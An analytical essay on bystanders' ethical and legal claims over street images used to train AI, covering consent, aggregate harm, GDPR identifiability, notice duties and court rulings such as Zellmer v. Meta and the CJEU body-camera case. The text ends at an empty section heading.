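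Contextual integrity gives the woman a strong case against anyone who searches the company's archive for her, but a fairly weak one against the training. A norm against strangers tracking her movements protects a great deal. It is harder to say what would be protected by a norm against using her blurred figure to train a program that removes objects from holiday photos.

### Consent

A bystander's most obvious complaint is that nobody asked her. Consent distinguishes surgery from assault, and most people seem to want it for AI training as well. In the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, while 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners were in favour. The question was about copyright holders rather than people who happen to be recorded, so the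 result is only indirect evidence of how people view bystanders' consent. Nissenbaum also cautions that widespread indignation is a sign that something may be wrong, not proof of it.

Even people who agree may not be agreeing to much. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that people can consent to the use of their data in training but cannot meaningfully consent to the many outputs the model will later produce. The person holding the camera cannot supply the missing consent either. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that what wearers of camera glasses are willing to do differs from what bystanders expect, and that this varies with the situation.

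Nobody needs permission to notice a red sweater, so a bystander's lack of consent gives her a complaint only if there is some other reason the company needed it. Whether there is such a reason is the point in dispute. A rule that everyone in a public picture must agree to it would also end most journalism and street photography. The airport researchers thought it was not feasible to ask everyone who passes through a public space, and it would be even harder for the driver of a camera car.

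This seems decisive against giving every pedestrian a veto in advance. It does not excuse a company from telling people afterwards or listening when they object, since neither requires stopping anyone in the street. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) observes that permission to collect an image has to be understood in relation to its intended use. So even where a company needs no consent to take a picture, it may still need consent for how it uses the picture.

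### Use as a means

Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, that is, as a tool for one's own purposes with no regard for theirs. Passengers use a bus driver as a means without wronging the driver, so the word "merely" matters. Nissenbaum has this kind of wrong in mind when she objects to consumer profiles, which let companies single people out as likely means to someone else's ends.

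At Jakarta's weekly car-free morning, for example, photographers take pictures of the runners and upload them to platforms such as FotoYu. Inside Indonesia's *Street photography, data, and consent* describes how people find their own pictures there by submitting a selfie, and usually pay between 9,000 and 100,000 rupiah (up to about nine Australian dollars) for a clear copy. Some photographers report earning as much as 3 million rupiah a day. They depend on these particular runners because they are selling pictures of the runners' faces.

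A company training on street footage can answer that it treats the woman more as a painter treats a crowd. It asks nothing of her, does not delay or deceive her, and would have done just as well if she had stayed at home. In a mapping survey she is hardly a means, since Apple would rather have the street without her. The complaint is stronger when the model is learning about people, as with Uber's road video, but pedestrians also stand to gain from that model. On the whole, this ground for a claim is stronger against the sellers of runners' portraits than against the makers of a pedestrian detector. Even if a person was useful, showing that she deserves a share of the proceeds would take a further argument about what each person contributed.

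### Change of purpose

Companies sometimes collect pictures for one purpose and later use them for another, which is commonly called "function creep". Inside Indonesia uses the term and mentions AI training as a possible next use for the runners' portraits. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) analyses a similar problem in AI assistants that remember earlier conversations. For example, a user describes a health problem to get advice, and the assistant later uses that information in a professional setting. The assistant obtained the information properly, but moving it to the new setting is wrong. The paper adds that the legal idea of a "purpose" only partly captures this problem. If a company describes its purpose as broadly as "improving our products", almost nothing it does with a picture counts as a change of purpose, even when the picture goes to new people on new terms.

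The company can fairly reply that it never told the woman any purpose and so broke no promise to her. Reuse is not wrong in itself either. Historians, for example, learn from street scenes that photographers took to sell as postcards. A company can also avoid the complaint by announcing at the start that it will use the recordings to train models, as Apple did for its surveys from March 2025.

So this ground protects people in older pictures much better than people in new ones. Apple's widened notice for Germany, for example, now covers older pictures. A resident who read the earlier notice and didn't ask for blurring, because the pictures were only for a map, would have a real grievance if Apple trained on them. The woman who never saw a notice has a weaker claim on this ground, although it is a little uncomfortable that her claim is weaker because the company told her nothing.

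### A whole city on record

Acts that are trivial individually can do damage together, which is called aggregate harm. Larry Hunter, a computer scientist whom Nissenbaum quotes, gave an example in 1985. Looking out of your window is harmless, but if you and all your neighbours wrote down everything you saw and pooled your notes, you would have a detailed profile of everyone who passed. People would behave differently in the street even if nobody ever consulted it. Franchi and colleagues cite a study of the movements of 1.5 million people in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. A camera fleet could easily collect four such points on the newspaper seller.

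Claims about what a company could do with such an archive are easily overstated. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) criticise the belief that AI can infer everything about a person from anything. They argue that developers often force a complicated idea to fit data that have little to do with it. Hunter's example requires only patient note-taking, not inference of that kind.

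A defender of the company can say that the newspaper seller's own pictures make no difference to the aggregate harm, because deleting them would leave the archive as threatening to everybody else as before. That is true, and it suggests that he shares his claim with everyone on the street and that the claim is to common rules, such as rules on how long companies keep footage and who may search it.

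The defender can also reply that the harm comes from the archive and has little to do with training. This reply matters more for an AI company, and it is mostly right. Hunter's neighbours would have no notes to pool if the company destroyed the footage after training its model, whereas destroying the model and keeping the footage would leave the newspaper seller no better off. The exception is a model used to search the archive, which can harm a whole group, such as street vendors, without identifying any of its members.

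### Seen, unseen and mis-seen

The arguments so far treat recording pedestrians as something a company must justify, but Xiang (2022) argues in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* that leaving people out can wrong them too. Xiang, who was Sony's head of AI ethics, distinguishes being unseen (missing from the data) from being mis-seen (the system gets you wrong). People want to be neither seen nor mis-seen, which Xiang calls a paradox because developers usually need pictures of people like you to get you right.

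Most of her examples involve faces. *Gender Shades* found that commercial gender classification programs were less accurate for women than for men, and for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Researchers have attributed such gaps to a lack of variety in the training pictures. People who appeared in few of those pictures were not protected from the systems built on them. In 2019, American police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a false face match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case collapsed.

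IBM tried to fix the imbalance with Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr. The photographs' licences covered copyright, but the people who later sued had never agreed to let their images be used to train face recognition. The lawsuits also targeted Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the collection to make their systems fairer. IBM announced that it was giving up its face recognition programme, partly because of the controversy.

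On the road the argument is stronger, because a car that doesn't see a pedestrian correctly may hit her. The woman on the crossing benefits from cars trained on images of other people, so it seems a little unfair for her to demand that developers leave out images of her. Removal could also hurt others. If wheelchair users asked for it more often than the rest of the public, cars would have fewer pictures of wheelchairs to learn from, and every wheelchair user would be at greater risk. She cannot accept such a risk on other people's behalf, even if she is willing to give up her own benefit.

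This limits what a bystander may claim but does not defeat her claim. A carmaker can cite safety to justify training a pedestrian detector, but Apple cannot do the same for a photo editor. Even the carmaker has to consider other ways of getting its pictures. Xiang discusses informed consent, data collection by trusted third parties, and synthetic images. She accepts that consent is difficult, though not impossible, for large and candid collections. Paid volunteers on a test track would probably not do all the unexpected things that people do in traffic. Better recognition is not always a benefit. Xiang says that banning police use of face recognition would resolve the tension.

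Xiang explores a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, which pedestrians would hold against the makers of the system. It does not give pedestrians any obligation to the company. So the woman probably cannot insist that a carmaker keep her out of its detector, as long as the company protects the footage and uses it for nothing else. She can insist on those conditions, and on being told, since none of these makes other pedestrians less safe.

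### The recording and the model

A person who makes a claim about the recording is asking the company to disclose it, keep it safe, limit its use or delete it. Making a claim over the model means asking the company to alter the model, stop using it or give it up. Before training, the two claims are hard to tell apart, because keeping the woman's picture out of the training set settles both.

After training, a bystander's claim over her picture is separate from any claim over the model. Suppose a cook finds a neighbour's notebook on a bench and learns a soup recipe from it. The neighbour can demand the notebook back, but few people would say that the cook must forget the recipe. A company has a weaker case than the cook, since making it alter a model does not interfere with anybody's thoughts. But one bystander's picture changes the weights very little, and other people, including pedestrians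 the model helps to protect, have an interest in its working well. One could still argue that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use, but that is a reason for a public authority to penalise the company, whether or not the bystander complains.

The balance is different for someone whose voice makes up much of the small dataset a company used to fine-tune a speech model. If the model can imitate him, the company can still reproduce his voice after deleting the recordings, so he has much the same reason to object to the model as to the recordings.

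## When the law counts a bystander as identifiable

The man whose voice a speech model can imitate can easily show that a company holds data about him, but the woman on the crossing has much more difficulty. Her difficulty matters more in law than in ethics because most data rights cover only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If nobody can tell from a picture who she is, she has no right to get a copy of it, have it deleted or object to its use, because the law does not treat it as data about her.

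American law on face scans raises a similar problem. In a case from Illinois, the court agreed that the law protects bystanders but still ruled against one.

### A man who never used Facebook

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) prohibits companies from collecting a person's retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of hand or face geometry unless they first tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get written permission. The list does not include photographs. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

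Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook had launched a feature in 2010, Tag Suggestions, that proposed names for the faces in people's photos. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a ruling by a US federal appeals court, describes four stages:

1. The software looked for faces in an uploaded photo and cropped each one.
2. It centred the face, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size.
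3. It converted the result into a "face signature", a string of numbers computed from millions of comparisons between pixels.
4. It compared the signature with stored face templates and deleted it at once, whether or not it found a match.

Facebook made templates only for its own users. It checked each new signature only against people who had switched on face recognition and were connected to whoever uploaded the photo. A signature lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

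The trial judge ruled for Facebook because it seemed absurd to make the company get written consent from every stranger in a picture or else give up the feature. The appeals court rejected this reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, and the legislature would not have needed both words if it had meant to protect only customers. Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the results are harsh, so Zellmer could sue a company he had never dealt with.

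Zellmer lost because of the word "identifier". He argued that BIPA covers any scan of face geometry, since it lists such scans without adding that they must identify anyone. The court replied that an identifier is something that identifies, and that every item on the list is unique to a person. It relied on an earlier case in which the US Supreme Court refused to call a woman a user of chemical weapons for putting an irritant on the doorknob of her husband's mistress, although the statutory definition seemed to cover it. BIPA applies only if the company could use the scan to identify somebody, even if it never does.

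Facebook relied on a declaration by one of its product managers that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature and that non-users' faces were anonymous to the company. Zellmer pointed out that signatures could predict age and gender and included the face's position in the photo. The judges answered that knowing someone's gender only rules out about half the population. The software had also matched Zellmer to a woman. The judges found no factual dispute for a jury to settle.

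Zellmer also complained that the company had published no schedule for deleting non-users' biometric data. The court held that a company owes this duty to the public in general, so he had suffered no injury of his own and could not sue over it.

Under the ruling, Zellmer was unidentifiable because he was a bystander. He had never joined Facebook, so the company had no template of his face to compare with a signature. The same kind of signature could help to identify his friends, because Facebook had templates of their faces. A company that stored signatures of strangers, or built templates of them, would be in a different position. In an earlier case, the same court had allowed Facebook users to sue over their templates. In Zellmer's case, the court left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

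The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) would probably not help the woman on the crossing, even if she were in Chicago. The act excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and a detector that draws a box around her does not measure her face to distinguish her from other people.

### Identifiable to whom?

Under EU law, a person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Relevant factors include the cost, the time, the available technology and the other information available to the searcher. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant.

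A sharp picture of a face, stored with the time and place, will usually pass this test. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) reports that the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg found that the outward-facing sensors in Mercedes's automated driving system initially capture personal data. It also reports that Sweden's authority has found that even lidar measurements can be personal data.

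Whether a person counts as identifiable can change when their data pass to someone else. The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the 2017 rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with random codes before passing the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). Some of the people complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

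The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. But coded data of this kind are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", a phrase that Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* quotes from the ruling. Whether they are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that a court must judge the duty to inform people from the collector's viewpoint at the time of collection. The agency knew who the commenters were, so it could not justify its failure to inform them by saying that Deloitte did not know.

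If a fleet operator keeps its original street pictures and sends blurred copies to a developer of image models, the pictures might be personal data for the operator but anonymous for the developer. The woman could then make requests to the operator but not to the developer, even though the developer has the model. She could still argue that the operator should have told her where the pictures were going. The comparison is not exact, because the agency had a list of names and a fleet operator does not. Uber's partners would find it harder to claim their data are anonymous, because they receive unblurred faces.

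### Giving data to get data

A company that photographs thousands of strangers usually cannot tell which pictures show a person who emails it. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company need not keep or acquire extra information about people solely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person, it need not meet requests for access, correction, deletion, restriction or portability unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

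This explains why Waymo and Apple ask for a place, a date and a time. The rule is sensible, because without it a company might have to build a face index of every pedestrian to answer the few who write in. But the woman has to tell the company where she was at 8:42 on Tuesday, and perhaps send a photograph of herself, to get it to delete a picture it had not connected with her.

Her request can also affect other people. Sella-Villa compares an access request to a free radical, a molecule that sets off chain reactions. Once one person in a recording has identified herself, the recording becomes personal data about her, and the others in it may become easier to identify. His example is a Danish prosecution in which video from a Tesla showed a car hitting a police officer. The recording was no longer anonymous once it was linked to a known officer and a known collision.

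### Can a model be anonymous?

The same test decides whether data protection law covers a trained model. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection regulators of the European Economic Area, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The board answered no in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A regulator has to look at each model, and should treat it as anonymous only if two things are true:

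- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to supply evidence. Regulators should consider people who get hold of the model unintentionally, and what someone with direct access to it could do, not only someone typing requests into a website.

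A model designed to give out personal data can never pass the test. The EDPB gives the example of a generator fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. For other models, the result depends on the kind of evidence described earlier. A pedestrian detector that returns only boxes and scores would probably pass. Stable Diffusion would probably fail, since researchers have extracted recognisable photographs of people from it, and one such person is enough. This would not give everyone in its training data a claim over its weights, because a model that can reproduce one man's portrait may retain nothing about the woman on the crossing.

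If a model passes the test for anonymity, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The test therefore matters to developers at least as much as to bystanders.

The Hamburg data protection authority had taken a different view five months earlier. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) holds that the models behind chatbots contain no personal data, so the GDPR does not regulate storing one. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the regulator's reasoning that a trained model lacks the "direct, targeted association to individuals" that the law requires. The regulator also accepted that a chatbot might produce personal data, and that people have rights over personal data in the system's inputs and outputs. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the paper, they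 can ask the provider or operator for information about that data, or to correct or delete it.

Hamburg is right that a model has no file on anybody, but the EDPB reasonably replies that information can relate to a person even when its encoding obscures the connection. A compressed photograph of a face, for example, is stored as numbers that look nothing like the face. If ordinary queries can extract someone's details from a model, the weights seem to hold those details in some form. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), also starts from the fact that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

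The disagreement makes no difference to most bystanders, since neither approach would count them as identifiable in a large model. It matters to someone whose data a model has memorised. Under the Hamburg view, that person could complain about each output that describes them but would have no claim over the language model itself. The Hamburg paper covers only language models, so it does not settle the question for image or voice generators.

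### The robotaxi on the corner

Sella-Villa considers an empty robotaxi driving past you. It detects that you are a person, tracks you for a few seconds and stores some of the data, which the company will use to train later fleets. He avoids the term "bystander privacy" because it suggests that companies collect the data by accident. In his account, a car has to sense people to drive safely, and the law then gives its maker reasons to keep the data.

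Sella-Villa separates two uses of the data. The first, which he calls proximate safety, is avoiding an immediate collision and settling who was at fault if one happens. EU rules require new cars to have event data recorders, which keep a short, anonymised record of the moments around a crash. British guidance for trials of automated vehicles suggests recording at least 30 seconds before a collision and 15 seconds after. Other systems in the car may store sensor recordings for much longer. Sella-Villa thinks that keeping pedestrians' data beyond such short periods, just in case of a dispute, would probably fail the balancing test for legitimate interest, because the extra footage does little for anyone's safety.

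The other use, iterative safety, is to improve later vehicles, for example by learning from near misses or updating maps. This includes training AI models, and the law encourages makers to collect more data for it. Under vehicle approval rules, makers are expected to keep testing and improving their safety systems. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a car was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a cautious maker records a lot. The EU's Data Act also requires makers to give owners access to data from connected products. Makers are supposed to share much of this data in anonymous form, but Sella-Villa argues that a recipient with enough of it could use one more piece of information, such as a Street View image, to link people's patterns of movement to their names.

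The EU's AI Act looks as though it should help bystanders. It classes a car's automated safety system as high-risk because the system is a safety component of a product that must pass an independent assessment before sale. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, identifying foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, and considering foreseeable misuse. The Act covers everyone affected, including people who aren't customers. For a robotaxi, this would mean asking whether anyone who receives the sensor data could identify the pedestrians.

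However, Article 9 does not apply directly to cars. Cars fall under Section B of the Act's first annex, so lawmakers must instead take such requirements into account when they update the vehicle rules. Even copying Article 9 word for word might not change much, because the system's intended purpose is safer driving, and keeping data to improve later vehicles serves that purpose. On Sella-Villa's reading, misuse would begin when somebody used the data to identify a pedestrian, not when a company trained a model on it.

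He concludes that pedestrians face a "privacy rights cliff" under the GDPR, with only the rights to notice and access left:

| Right | Why Sella-Villa thinks that a pedestrian lacks it |
|---|---|
| Objection | The maker can rely on legal duties, a contract or the protection of life, and the right to object does not cover these grounds |
| Deletion | The maker needs the data to meet legal duties or defend itself against claims |
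| Portability | This right requires consent or a contract with the pedestrian |
| Correction | It is hard to say what a pedestrian would correct in sensor data |

This seems too pessimistic about the right to object. The contract ground covers only contracts to which the person is a party, and the woman on the crossing has no contract with a carmaker. Even if the law requires a carmaker to improve its cars, that does not mean it must keep her picture. Waymo relies on legitimate interest, a ground to which people can object. So the cliff depends partly on which ground a company chooses. Sella-Villa's description of the identifiability test also draws on the 2023 judgment in the SRB case, which the Court of Justice has since set aside. This barely weakens his argument, because the Court still looks at what each recipient can do.

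He is more persuasive about the remaining rights. Notice and access let a pedestrian find out how much a company has recorded but not change any of it, and requesting access links her name to the recording.

### Groups without names

The tests so far apply to one person at a time. Sella-Villa notes that information about which group someone belongs to has typically not been enough to count as personal data. Franchi and colleagues show what this leaves out. They obtained 25,232,608 dashcam pictures of New York City from Nexar, which had already obscured the people in them, and tried to do what a hostile authority might do with them.

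The researchers started with food trucks, using an off-the-shelf model that answers questions about images to look for them in 500,000 random pictures. People spent four hours checking the pictures it flagged, and the researchers then trained a small detector on the results for 44 hours. Running on one graphics chip, the detector went through the whole collection in 36 hours and marked 196,183 pictures. The researchers compared its most confident detections with the city's records of vending violations. The median violation was 127 feet from the nearest detection.

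They also looked for delivery workers by asking the first model whether a picture showed a cyclist with a box on their back. About 70% of the pictures it flagged were right, which was enough to map where delivery workers gather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They ran similar searches for nurses, protesters, police officers, dog owners and people in religious dress.

The 127-foot figure does not prove that the detector found the trucks inspectors had fined, because trucks and inspectors both gather on busy streets and would often be close together anyway. At a setting strict enough to make 90% of its detections correct, the detector also missed half the trucks in the test pictures. But an authority deciding where to send officers doesn't need to find every truck. About 75% of the city's mobile food vendors have no permit, and 96% of its street vendors are immigrants. In 2023 the police issued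 vendors more than 1,200 criminal summonses, nearly six times as many as in 2019.

The newspaper seller is exposed in the same way. A map of street vendors names nobody, so its holder might not have any personal data. An officer who follows the map to his corner at eight in the morning will find him and can ask for his name. By then the harm has started, and the law of personal data may not have applied to the map at all. Deleting his pictures would not remove his street from the map.

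Franchi and colleagues respond with contextual integrity, a standard based on the whole flow of information. It would let a health authority learn roughly where food vendors work but stop the police from tracking one vendor from day to day. It is a better fit than identifiability, but it requires a rule about who may receive the information, which a vendor cannot enforce alone with a deletion request.

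### Does blurring protect bystanders or remove their rights?

Blurring protects bystanders' privacy but also limits their rights over the images, and the extent of each effect depends on the person. If a company blurs a woman on a crossing well enough that nobody can reasonably identify her, her picture becomes anonymous and she loses her rights over it. She can no longer ask for a copy, or object when the company trains an image generator on her coat and bag. Apple's practice is consistent with this, since it accepts access and deletion requests only for unblurred imagery.

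This is probably a good trade for her. The right to delete one frame, if she can find it, is worth less than a blur that the company applies to everybody without waiting for requests. She loses only if she objects to helping build the generator. Even then, she could in principle object before the blurring happens, because blurring a face is itself a use of personal data. Apple keeps its raw pictures for 12 months, which gives her some time to object. A camera that blurred faces within a second would give her almost none, as Zellmer found with a signature that disappeared almost as soon as it was created.

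Blurring a face does not always make a picture anonymous. In *Grillo v. Google* (2014), a Canadian case that Franchi and colleagues describe, Google published a Street View picture of a woman outside her home in Quebec. Google had blurred her face but not her licence plate or address, and the court found that other people could still recognise her.

European guidance that the EDPB uses requires more for anonymity than hiding a face. Data can count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in them, link records about the same person or infer things about that person. If a collection fails any of these tests, the regulator has to examine the risk of identification closely. Blurred pictures of the newspaper seller would fail all three, because the same figure stands at the same stall every morning. He should therefore keep his rights even though his face is hidden, and a company that treats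 every blurred picture as anonymous would be wrong about him and about anyone whose face its software missed.

Companies also have reason to prefer anonymity because it frees them from a set of duties at once. Yet a company does not need to identify pedestrians to meet some of those duties, such as putting a notice on its cars, publishing the date it will delete its footage, and refusing to sell pictures to people who want to track vendors. The updated vehicle rules that Sella-Villa places hope in could impose these duties on carmakers even if they blur their footage.

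## Claims from being recorded without notice or consent

In Europe, a clear image of a passerby is usually personal data, so a company has legal obligations to the people it films even if it later blurs the footage or never trains a model on it. American law has few such rules for filming faces in the street, but it protects conversations much more strictly. People who merely attended a recorded meeting are now using that protection in claims against a company that they say trained AI on their words.

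### Telling people that they are on camera

The GDPR has two rules on telling people that a company is using their data. Article 13 covers data the company collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets from another source, such as a broker. Both require much the same information: who is responsible, what the data are for, the legal ground, who will receive them, how long the company will keep them, and what rights the person has. The articles differ in when the company must provide this information and in their exceptions.

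| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The person | Anyone or anything else |
| Deadline | When the company collects the data | Within a reasonable time, at most a month |
| Main exceptions | The person already knows | The person already knows, or telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |

Camera operators had good reason to prefer Article 14. A pedestrian filmed by a car does not actively provide any data, so a company could say that it did not collect the data "from" her. It could then argue that tracing and writing to every pedestrian would take disproportionate effort, and put a notice on its website instead.

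The Court of Justice rejected this reading on 18 December 2025 (C-422/24). Stockholm's public transport company, SL, had given its ticket inspectors body cameras that recorded video and sound throughout a shift. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026), the cameras overwrote their footage after one minute unless the inspector pressed a button to keep it, for instance when issuing a fine. Sweden's data protection authority fined SL 16 million kronor (about €1.42 million), a quarter of it for giving passengers too little information. One court upheld the fine, but an appeal court annulled it, finding that Article 13 did not apply (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice which article applied.

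The judges applied Article 13 of the GDPR rather than Article 14 because the choice depends on where the data come from. A camera collects data by observing the passenger, so the data come from the passenger, even one who does nothing and doesn't know about the camera. The judges also noted that Article 14 would let a company film people first and tell them later, which might make hidden surveillance easier. SL's footage was mostly deleted within a minute, but this did not change the result.

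In its press release, *GDPR* (2025), the Court accepts a privacy notice given in layers, with the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. SL's inspectors therefore do not have to read out a notice to everyone they meet.

### Cars

In *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026), the Court ruled only on body cameras that ticket inspectors wear on public transport. But its reasoning depends on the camera observing people, and a camera on a car roof does that too. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, conclude that the ruling reaches vehicle cameras, dashcams, drones and smart glasses, and note that Austria's Federal Administrative Court had already applied Article 13 to footage from vehicles. They are probably right about vehicles, so a fleet operator can no longer excuse a failure to inform pedestrians by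 saying there are too many of them.

German regulators have suggested that a vehicle with a dashcam should show the operator's name, a camera symbol and a short web address on its various sides, according to DataGuidance, which adds that German cars with dashcams do not typically look like this. A camera car with its maker's name on the door comes closer to giving such notice, but a pedestrian has only a few seconds to read it and may be facing the other way.

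The information missing from the sign may matter more than the sign's size. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, which the Court drew on, call for the first layer of notice to include anything that would surprise people. Someone who sees a mapping car expects its pictures to be used for a map, and probably does not expect them to train an image generator, so there is a good argument that the car itself, and not only a web page, should mention AI training.

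Article 13 also requires a company to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. That is a serious obstacle to training on old street pictures, because the company does not know who most of the people in them are and cannot rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. It can avoid the problem only if the pictures are already anonymous or its original notice covered training.

Article 14 applies to a developer that buys footage from someone else's fleet, because the developer did not observe anybody itself. It can argue that informing each person would take disproportionate effort and publish a general notice instead. The company that trains the model may therefore owe pedestrians less information than the company whose car filmed them.

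### Glasses

Smart glasses are a harder case because it is not obvious who is filming. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court held that a man whose home security camera also covered the public street could not rely on this exception. His camera was fixed and ran all the time, however, and the case for regulating a tourist who takes one snapshot with her glasses is much weaker.

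When Meta trains on a picture that a wearer sent to its assistant, it cannot rely on the wearer's private purposes as a defence. It is less clear whether Meta must immediately notify the people in the picture. If the glasses count as Meta's own camera, Meta has collected the data by observation and Article 13 applies. It would then be hard to defend a design that leaves the warning light off while the camera serves AI features. Meta would answer that the wearer took the picture and passed it on, which makes the wearer another source, so that Article 14 and its exception apply instead. Fritz and Pfleger include glasses but do not address this question. The wearer's choice of when to take the picture supports Meta's argument, which would be much weaker for glasses that automatically photograph their surroundings every few seconds.

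### What a missing notice costs the company

A regulator can fine a company for a missing notice, as Sweden's did, but the bystander gets nothing from the fine. A second ruling, *Mousse* (January 2025), may help her more. It concerned a French railway company that made customers state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The Court of Justice held that a company cannot rely on legitimate interest if it did not tell people what that interest was when it collected their data.

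Together with the body-camera ruling, this gives the woman on the crossing a surprisingly strong argument. If the operator collected the picture from her and did not tell her why, it may have no legal ground for using the picture for training or anything else. The argument seems to be untested for training data, and a company would reply that the sign on its car and the page it links to were enough. But she would not have to show that the model kept anything of her or that she suffered any harm.

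### Legitimate interest, step by step

Suppose a mapping firm has given adequate notice and wants to train an image generator on its street pictures, which include faces. It cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, so it relies on legitimate interest, which requires passing a three-step test.

The firm has to name an interest that is lawful, specific and real, which is easy to do. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not against the law. Building a photo-editing tool would qualify, though "improving our products" might be too vague.

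Next, the firm must need these data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The Court noted that the tennis federation could have asked its members first. A mapping firm can't ask everyone it records, but it can blur their faces. Training on blurred faces barely reduced performance in the street-scene tests described earlier, so a firm that keeps faces sharp to train an image generator would probably fail this requirement. It would have a better case for keeping them sharp to train its blurring software. So would a carmaker that wants to learn where pedestrians are looking, although the option of using generated replacement faces may weaken the carmaker's case.

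Finally, the firm weighs its interest against those of the people in the pictures. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models lists factors in this balance, including how sensitive the data are, how the use could affect people, and whether they could reasonably expect it. Publishing a privacy policy does not by itself make a use expected. The firm can shift the balance in its favor by taking precautions beyond what the law requires, such as masking identities, leaving time between collecting pictures and training on them so that people can object, or letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

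The balance probably favours the firm in the case of the woman, whose blurred figure appears in a few frames. The case of the newspaper seller, whom blurring does not hide, is closer. The firm's position is weaker still for pictures taken outside a clinic or a place of worship, since they can indicate someone's health or religion, which the GDPR protects under a separate, stricter rule. A careful firm would leave such pictures out of its training set.

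### The right to object

Even if a company's legitimate interest outweighs people's interests in general, anyone can object to the processing under Article 21 of the GDPR "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop using that person's data unless it can show that it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests or that it needs the data for a legal claim. While the company considers the objection, the person can require it to set the data aside, and if the objection succeeds, they can have the data erased.

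The requirement that an objection relate to a person's "particular situation" seems to be an obstacle for bystanders. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has an obvious reason to object to pictures of her street corner. Someone who dislikes image generators has a weaker reason, though the regulation does not set a minimum for how strong the reason must be.

The second half of the rule is much more favourable to her. One picture adds almost nothing to a model, so it is hard for a company to argue that it has a compelling need for hers, though the same fact undermines her claim to a share of the profits. Wheelchair users might disappear from a carmaker's data if many of them objected, but her objection alone does not create that risk.

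In practice, she still has to help the company find the picture in the weeks between the car's visit and the start of training, when a bystander is least likely to know about either.

### People in other people's posts

The most important European ruling on AI training so far concerned social media posts rather than camera recordings. In May 2025 the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta was due to start.

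It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would be as effective, since a model of this kind needs a great deal of data. It also thought Meta had done enough to reduce the effect. Meta would use only posts that were already public, had told users about its plans, and would remove direct identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. Users could also make their posts private or object.

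A man in the background of someone else's holiday picture cannot make the post private, and Meta did not notify him. The Cologne judges did consider people like him when they discussed sensitive data, which companies may normally use only under narrow exceptions. A public photo might show a stranger in a wheelchair or at a political rally. Drawing on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines, the Cologne court held that the ban on using such data applies to a third party's data only once that person asks for its removal.

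The ruling puts the duty to act on the person affected. This makes sense for search engines, which cannot check every page in advance and can delete a link on request. It works poorly for AI training. People can find search results about themselves by typing in their own names, but a bystander in the background of a picture will probably never learn that the picture exists, and by the time he does, a model may have trained on it.

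The court decided in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination, and no bystander was a party to the case. Another court could take a different view in a full trial.

### The fate of Article 88c

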